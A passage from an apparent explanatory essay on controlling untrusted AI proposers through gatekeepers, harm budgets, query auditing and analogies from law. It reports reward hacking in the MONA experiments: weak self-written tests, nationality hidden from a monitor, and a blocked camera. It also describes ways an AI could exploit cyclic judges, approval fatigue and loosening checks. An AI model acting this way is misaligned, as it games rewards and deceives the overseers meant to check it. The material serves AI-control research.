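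For a common type of budget and question, the true loss exceeds the intended one by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Regehr and colleagues also describe a safe alternative, in which the official tracks the remaining budget instead of what the questioner has used. After each answer, the official chooses a new remaining budget that, together with the loss from that answer, fits within the old one. When each question uses little of the budget, one filter of this kind allows on average about 57 percent more simple questions than the older method it improves on.

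### When a refusal gives something away

A refusal can reveal a secret, as it did when the official released the floor area of every building except the shelter. An official who keeps track of what past answers add up to can still reveal a secret by ignoring what past refusals revealed.

*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Vitaly Shmatikov, gives an example that can be adapted to staff bonuses. Suppose a city will publish statistics about three employees' bonuses but must not reveal anyone's exact bonus. The AI asks for the total, and the official answers $15,000. The AI then asks for the largest bonus. If it were $7,000, nobody could tell who received it, so the official would answer. If it were $5,000, all three must have received $5,000, so the official would refuse. Because the official refuses only in that case, the AI can infer all three bonuses from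 the refusal.

In a second example, each value lies between 0 and 100, and nobody may learn any value to within 1. The AI asks for the sum of the first two values, and the official refuses. The sum must therefore be close to 0 or close to 200, because any other sum would leave both values uncertain. The AI then asks for the sum of the second and third values, and the official answers 50. The second value therefore can't be near 100, so the first two are both between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

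Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed in *Simulatable auditing* that the official decide whether to answer a question without looking at the true answer. The decision may depend only on the new question and on the earlier questions and answers, all of which the AI already has. The AI could then predict every refusal, so it would learn nothing new from a refusal. In the bonus example, the official knows from the total that all three bonuses might be equal, so they would refuse to give the largest bonus whatever it was.

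This rule also makes the official refuse harmless questions. If the bonuses were $3,000, $5,000 and $7,000, publishing the largest would have been safe. The rule can become useless when the data have known limits. Suppose each record is a yes or a no, and the AI asks how many people in a group said yes. An answer of "all of them" would reveal everyone's record, so an official who had to rule out every such possibility could never answer.

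The auditor in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead works out everything that each refusal reveals and uses this, along with the earlier answers, in later decisions. This would have stopped the second question in the example with values from 0 to 100.

The privacy filters of Rogers and of Whitehouse avoid the problem because they halt based on the $\varepsilon$ of each question, which the questioner already knows, and not on the data. A city official can do something similar with other harms by announcing in advance how much each kind of change counts against a budget. A refusal then reveals only that the budget has run out.

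### Cash reports and the law against splitting

US law has required reports of large cash transactions for more than fifty years, and lawmakers later added measures against splitting transactions to avoid these reports. Banks must report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Exceeding the threshold triggers a report rather than a refusal, but people who want to avoid attention still have a reason to stay below it.

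The law counters splitting in two ways. First, a bank must add together the cash transactions it knows to be for the same person on the same business day, so someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report. Depositing the second sum the next day or at another bank doesn't trigger one. Second, to cover those cases, the law makes it a crime, called *structuring*, to split transactions in order to avoid a report, even if the money itself is legal.

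The crime depends on the person's intent, which is harder to establish than a total. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, bought cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each from several banks. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that someone meant to avoid the report. The change also made it easier to catch innocent people, such as shopkeepers who kept their deposits small to avoid paperwork. Since 2019 the IRS may seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was trying to hide another crime.

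The reporting rule's main weakness is that it produces too many reports. Congress's audit agency, GAO (2024), put the number of cash reports at roughly 167 million over ten years. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With that adjustment, it would have reached about $72,880 by 2023. According to GAO, a threshold at that level would have cut reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies looked at only a small share of the reports they received.

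How useful the reports are depends on whether one counts the investigations they start or the ones they help. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticises the law, reported that cash reports led to only 9.2 percent of IRS criminal investigations. It also counted more than 28.7 million filings in fiscal 2025, but that total includes other kinds of report, such as those on suspicious activity. The IRS's investigators emphasise how often they use the filings. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* reports a 98 percent conviction rate in cases that used them for fiscal 2023 to 2025. Both accounts can be right, since a report that nobody noticed when it arrived may help once an investigation has begun. But the conviction rate doesn't show how many of those cases would have failed without the reports.

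Raising the threshold would save work but would also let people move more cash without it being reported. FinCEN estimated that doubling it would have cut cash reports by 65 percent in 2018, and police and prosecutors told GAO that they feared losing information. In June 2026, Republican members of Congress wrote to FinCEN asking for a higher threshold and putting the yearly cost of complying with the law at $59 billion, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was considering raising it. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that the new thresholds might also depend on how long a bank has known a customer. Familiar customers are probably safer on average, but an untrusted one could behave well for years to qualify for a higher threshold.

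Along the south-western border, the government has instead lowered the reporting threshold. A temporary order made money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses in certain areas report cash transactions above $200. PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware* describes how this caught so many small payments that a later order raised the threshold to $1,000. The version in force from March to September 2026 also required businesses to check the identity of customers they already knew, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch*. A lower threshold makes splitting more laborious, but it also creates more reports that somebody has to read.

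### Splitting a project in environmental review

The problem is harder in environmental law, because it's less obvious which proposals belong together. A developer may present a large project as several small ones to avoid a full environmental study.

Ireland once required an environmental impact study for peat extraction only if the site covered at least 50 hectares. A company could dig up a bog in sections of 49 hectares without one. The industry was steadily destroying valuable bogs, yet no peat extraction project had ever undergone a study. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled that a country may not set thresholds without taking into account the cumulative effect of projects. When national authorities decide whether a smaller project needs a study, EU law now requires them to consider its effects together with those of existing and approved projects nearby.

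This rule applies regardless of who the developer is or what they intended, since ten companies with 49 hectares each do as much damage as one company with 490. But the authority looks mainly at what already exists or has approval, so it may judge the first section almost in isolation. It sees the full extent of the damage only when the last sections come up for approval, after most of the bog has gone.

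American courts have also ruled against splitting. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an agency must consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time and their effects add up. A developer can avoid this by waiting for one approval before making the next proposal. In 2014 a federal appeals court went somewhat further and ruled that the energy regulator should have reviewed four connected upgrades to one gas pipeline together.

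The Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom to decide what to study in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The agency that approved the railway had produced a study of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court faulted it for not fully examining the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, and that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable decisions about how much its study should cover.

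Nobody had split the railway into smaller projects, so the decision doesn't itself permit splitting, but it does make it harder to challenge an agency that treats two related projects as separate. Earlier in 2025, the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations that had required agencies to count actions whose effects are minor individually but significant together. The US rules now leave more to the agency's judgement, whereas the EU rule requires agencies to look at the other projects.

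A practical reason for the American approach is that almost any railway, road or power line leads to further building, and an agency that had to study all of it might never finish. A city official who judged each proposal by everything that could follow from it would have the same difficulty.

### Choosing the unit and the account

A budget needs a unit that measures the harm it is meant to prevent. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses bits of information. In its system, an AI auditor answers questions about confidential files with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a limit of 50 questions keeps the total leak to 100 bits. This prevents anyone from copying the files, but a questioner could still find a four-digit door code, which contains less than 14 bits, with 14 yes-or-no questions.

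For a city budget, the official would have to weigh shorter library hours against a higher risk of a water outage. If no rate of exchange seems right, the official can set a separate limit on the total of each kind of harm, though the city must then be prepared to reach all the limits at once. Whichever unit the official uses, the AI must not estimate how much harm each proposal does, because it could make a large harm count as a small one.

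The official must also know which proposals to count against the same budget. Banks link transactions by customer, so a customer can avoid reports by using several banks. A privacy filter keeps one budget for the list of patients, no matter who asks. This is safer when the proposer can act under several names. A city could similarly set a budget for its library service instead of for the AI that proposes the cuts. This can still fail if the same harm is split between two budgets. A patient on two clinics' lists, each with a privacy budget of 5, has a possible total privacy loss of 10.

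The auditor in *Agentic Witnessing* keeps no long-term memory, so that an attack in one session can't affect the next. This also means that a questioner who could open a second session would start with a full budget, unless something outside the auditor kept count.

### When the budget runs out

An untrusted proposer will use whatever the budget allows, so the official should set it no higher than the harm the city could accept. A budget of 5 that resets every year permits a loss of 50 over ten years. Resetting makes sense only for harms that the city can repair in the meantime, such as a backlog of road maintenance. Privacy loss can't be repaired this way, because the old answers remain public.

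The AI could deliberately use up a budget that never renews, just as it could use up an allowance for wrongful approvals. For example, it could ask so many trivial questions about the clinic that the city would be unable to publish figures during an overdose crisis. The official can make this harder by reserving part of the budget for questions from someone else.

When the budget for a repairable harm runs out, the official could compare the accumulated result with the original default, as in a final vote on the whole, and start a new budget only if the city is better off. The budget should be small enough that it runs out while the city can still reverse the changes.

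## Do AI proposers and their checkers fit these models?

The guarantee for a single gatekeeper assumes that it ranks outcomes without cycles. Developers already use language models in a similar role, as "judges" that pick the better of two answers to the same question, and researchers have measured how often these choices form a cycle.

### How often AI judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. The judge saw an instruction and two language models' answers to it, and estimated which answer followed the instruction better. Xu and colleagues took answers from three models at a time and counted how often the judge preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, while also preferring the third to the first. They showed every pair in both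 orders and averaged the results, because judges tend to favour an answer because of its position.

GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed a cycle for about 4 percent of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality, and for about 8 percent when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices formed a cycle for 21 to 23 percent, regardless of the gap in quality. A judge that chose at random within each pair would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time.

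The order of the answers explains much of this. For more than 96 percent of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a different verdict on at least one pair when the two answers were swapped. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles where order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suspect that its criteria can work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are close in quality.

Changing the judge's instructions helped little. A checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly. Step-by-step reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but produced more cycles, and letting it declare a tie increased both order sensitivity and cycles. Showing each pair in both orders helped more, giving GPT-4-Turbo 17 to 44 percent fewer cycles than showing each pair in one random order. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes cleaning the judge's training data instead.

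Xu and colleagues also ran a tournament that compared every model with every other and gave each one an overall score. The resulting ranking agreed better with human opinion than a ranking based on comparisons with a single fixed model. A gatekeeper can't run such a tournament, because it doesn't have all the options at the start. But it can refuse to accept anything worse than an earlier default. This rule protects a judge whose preferences form a cycle, just as it protects an official who can't compare a park with a clinic. However, the judge may then refuse good changes because its own preferences are inconsistent.

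### Are newer models more consistent?

The evidence doesn't show steady improvement. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7 percent of GPT-4o's testable judgements, 12.2 percent of Llama-4's and 15.3 percent of Gemini-2.5's, although the latter two models are newer.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral wrongs was worse. The wrongs were of seven kinds, such as disloyalty and the violation of something sacred. Each model judged twelve sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model was at least as likely as not to follow a single ranking on every pair. Only eight sets met a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking with a probability of at least 90 percent.

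GPT-5.2 did much better than the others, passing the weak test in ten of its twelve sets and the strict test in six. No other model passed the strict test more than once. But even GPT-5.2 gave consistent results across both orders at only three of the six levels of severity. Across all five models, reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Wasson and colleagues note that people show similar reversals.

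All five models answered without reasoning first, and models that reason may answer differently. Moral wrongs may also be harder to rank than budgets. A city therefore can't infer from this result how consistent a current model would be if it had time to study a budget, but the result is a reason to test for order effects.

A city that runs that test on averaged answers can miss the problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five seemed to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. For three of those models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Xu and colleagues likewise found no cycles once they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions. A gatekeeper rules on one proposal at a time, so a proposer can exploit a cycle that disappears in the average.

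### What a cycle is worth to a proposer

Suppose a city uses an AI judge as its gatekeeper, and the judge prefers budget A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the city starts with A, the proposer can offer C and then B. The judge approves both, so the city ends up with B, although the judge prefers A to B. Wasson and colleagues mention the classic version of this argument, the "money pump", in which someone with cyclic preferences makes a series of acceptable trades and ends up with what they started with, but less money.

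The proposer needs only one such cycle, so a low average rate gives little protection. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four small or older models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, 0.8 to 4.1 percent of all groups of three summaries formed a cycle. But eight summaries make 56 groups of three, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For the worst combination of document and judge, 30 percent of the groups formed cycles. An AI with thirty draft budgets would have 4,060 groups of three to choose from, and at a rate of 0.8 percent, about 32 of them would form cycles.

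It is less clear how much the city would lose. Xu and colleagues found most cycles among answers of similar quality, so one trip around a cycle may do little harm. The harm could add up over many trips, as with harms too small to notice, but neither team tested this by leading a judge through a long chain of proposals.

It also matters whether the contradictions are random. If they are, the gatekeeper can ask the judge the same question several times and take the most common answer. Gupta and Kumar consider the cycles they found to be scattered noise, partly because removing cycles from the rankings didn't bring them closer to human ones. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that models' inconsistencies aren't all random. If a model has a single ranking and makes random errors, and it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent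 of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. All the models in that study broke this rule more than random errors could explain. A model can break the rule without forming a cycle, so the two findings are compatible. But a proposer could learn a regular pattern, and repeating the question wouldn't remove it.

If several different models vote, the majority's preferences can form a cycle even if each model's preferences are consistent.

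A judge could instead score each budget and approve a change only if the score doesn't fall. This rules out cycles, provided the same budget always gets the same score. But the scores may be unreliable. Gupta and Kumar had their four judges grade summaries from 1 to 5 and calculated how wide a range around each grade had to be to contain the human grade 90 percent of the time. The range covered about three of the five grades for relevance and nearly all five for fluency.

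### Taking the first offer

A gatekeeper gains from competition between proposers only if it hears more than one of them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested AI buyers in a market simulated by Microsoft researchers. The buyers shopped for restaurant meals and contractors' services on behalf of customers, and other AI agents made offers on behalf of businesses. Each buyer had instructions to find the cheapest business that met all of its customer's requirements.

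The buyers accepted the first offer to arrive 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer.

A business's place in a list mattered much less. When a search returned three identical businesses, the leading models chose each about equally often. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the buyers settled for the first acceptable offer without comparing offers.

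If the official in the parks example accepts the first offer that beats the default, rival proposers compete to be early instead of moderating their offers, and the winner can still ask for $20 million. A city could hold all offers until a deadline and show them to the official together. Choices from search lists were spread evenly, which suggests that this might help, but those lists contained only names and descriptions, not offers.

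When the buyers got a hundred search results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer list led buyers to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrived early. Requiring a proposer to submit many options could have the same effect on an AI gatekeeper.

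These are 2025 models, and later ones may be more patient. The 2026 results on moral choices show only that the order of two options on a page still affects newer models.

### People who approve what agents do

In the formal models, a human gatekeeper reads every proposal, but people who supervise AI agents often stop doing so. Anthropic measured how people use its agents and found that experienced users let the agent act without asking more often than new users do. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to watch for trouble instead of approving actions in advance. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both regard "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of confirmation prompts, because people get used to the prompts and approve them without looking.

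A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret, as it was for New York's school budgets. The agent may be asking only for sensible things, or the person may have stopped checking.

One response is to ask for approval less often. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends that a person approve high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and any others the user specifies. This saves attention for the decisions that need it, but gives an untrusted proposer a reason to stay below the threshold for approval. Some companies and regulators favour relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable, but an untrusted agent could behave well until the checks loosen, like a bank customer seeking a higher reporting threshold.

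Agents can also decide when to consult the user. Anthropic found that its agents check in more often as tasks become more complex. This helps if the agent is honest, but an untrusted agent that chooses when to consult the user controls the agenda, because the user rules only on what the agent brings up.

A person who judges an agent's actions one at a time can also miss the harm they do in combination. Baum and colleagues propose that the person do most of the work before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the person writes down what the agent may do, which values it should respect, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person reads the agent's logs and its reasons for its choices, and revises the rules. They draw on research into automated machinery, which found that constant monitoring is the part of supervision that people do worst, because their attention drifts and odd events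 come to seem normal.

Rules written in advance have an advantage over a series of approvals because, like a budget for total harm, they don't shift each time the agent gets a proposal approved. But an untrusted agent can leave things out of its account of what it did.

### Training a proposer not to plan ahead

Steering over several rounds is most dangerous when the proposer makes one proposal because of what it will make possible later. The usual way of training AI agents encourages this. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action at time $t$ that leads to the highest total reward,

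$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots ,$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If an early action makes a later one more profitable, the early action gets part of the credit.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to maximise only

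$$r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t ,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to take steps towards a distant goal, but only steps whose value the overseer can see.

In the earlier example, a company offers to process a city's building permits, then raises its fee once the city has let its clerks go. Under ordinary training, an AI negotiator for the company would learn to make the cheap first offer because of the profit it brings later. With MONA, the later profit adds nothing to the reward for the first offer. The overseer could still reward the offer for its future usefulness, so MONA prevents this strategy only if the overseer wouldn't approve of trapping the city.

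Farquhar and colleagues credit Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents" as a forerunner of MONA. Such agents would choose actions for the approval those actions receive rather than for their results. MONA turns a similar idea into a training method that researchers can test.

In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not their thoroughness. The reward for the program depended on passing those tests, so the agent helped set the standard for its own work. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.

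In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. Its rewrites had begun to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on the applicant's nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

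The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality indirectly.

The third experiment used a simple grid world. An agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so it could push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as the designers intended.

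In this experiment, as Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but longer planning also made it more likely to block the camera. In the case they tested, at least one planning horizon still gave good results even when approval was very inaccurate.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves out

The overseer has to judge an action by what they expect from it rather than by what actually happens. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision after each summary, and based their approval on the result. Judging by results, though usually good practice, restored the incentive that MONA was meant to remove, and the agent went back to conveying nationality because summaries that did so led to better results.

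The drawback is that the agent can't easily learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would have marked it down, but it turned out to be brilliant. In early pilot experiments since then, with approval from a trained model, no cheating was observed in a simple environment, but the agents lost much of their ability to do the task. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor well enough by other means.

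MONA also doesn't affect what a proposer can gain in one step. An AI that asks for $20 million for parks, or picks whichever of eight options benefits it most, doesn't need a later round. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making the action look better than it is. Aims that an agent acquired earlier may also survive training, and MONA doesn't guarantee that the agent won't pursue them over several steps.

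The size of a step therefore matters. If a step is too large, the whole harmful plan may fit inside it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Choosing the step size resembles choosing whether to split or bundle a city's proposals, except that here the overseer's side chooses.

### Checkers that estimate the risk of harm

A gatekeeper might also refuse any action whose risk of harm is too high, but nobody knows the true risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how an AI checker could still bound it. The checker considers many theories of how the world works and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. It then judges an action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

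To decide which theories are plausible, the checker lists them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.4 percent:

| Theory | Probability | Kept? | Risk of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | Yes | 1% |
| Second | 19.9% | Yes | 6% |
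| Third | 0.1% | No | 50% |

The checker treats the risk as 6 percent, although the average over the three theories is about 2 percent. It therefore refuses if the city's limit is 5 percent.

Bengio and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true risk never exceeds this estimate, however many actions the agent proposes. The proof requires that the checker consider the true theory among its candidates and that $\alpha$ be smaller than $\delta$ times the probability the checker initially assigned to that theory. If that probability was 10 percent and the city wants to be 95 percent sure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.5 percent.

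The estimate can use everything the checker has observed so far, so this gatekeeper is history-aware. If the Eastside branch has closed, a good theory will predict more harm from cutting the bus. But the guarantee limits the risk of each action, not the total risk of a sequence. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, 25 actions that each carry a 10 percent risk have about a 93 percent chance of causing harm at least once.

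They tested several such checkers on a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. Even a checker that knew the true risk of every option allowed frequent explosions when its risk limit was 10 percent per action. With a low enough limit, it prevented nearly all of them.

A city can limit the risk from a whole sequence of actions by dividing a total risk allowance among them, as in alpha-spending. With a total allowance of 5 percent, the chance of any harm is at most 5 percent plus $\delta$, the chance that the risk estimates are too low. This limit applies only to events that the city has defined as harm, so cuts too small to meet the definition could still add up.

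Strict limits also make a cautious checker hard to use. In the experiment, a checker with a small $\alpha$ kept so many pessimistic theories that it refused almost everything, so the agent earned little reward. With a large $\alpha$, the checker often underestimated the risk of dangerous options. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the estimates for realistic problems and how to stop an agent from finding actions whose risk the checker underestimates.
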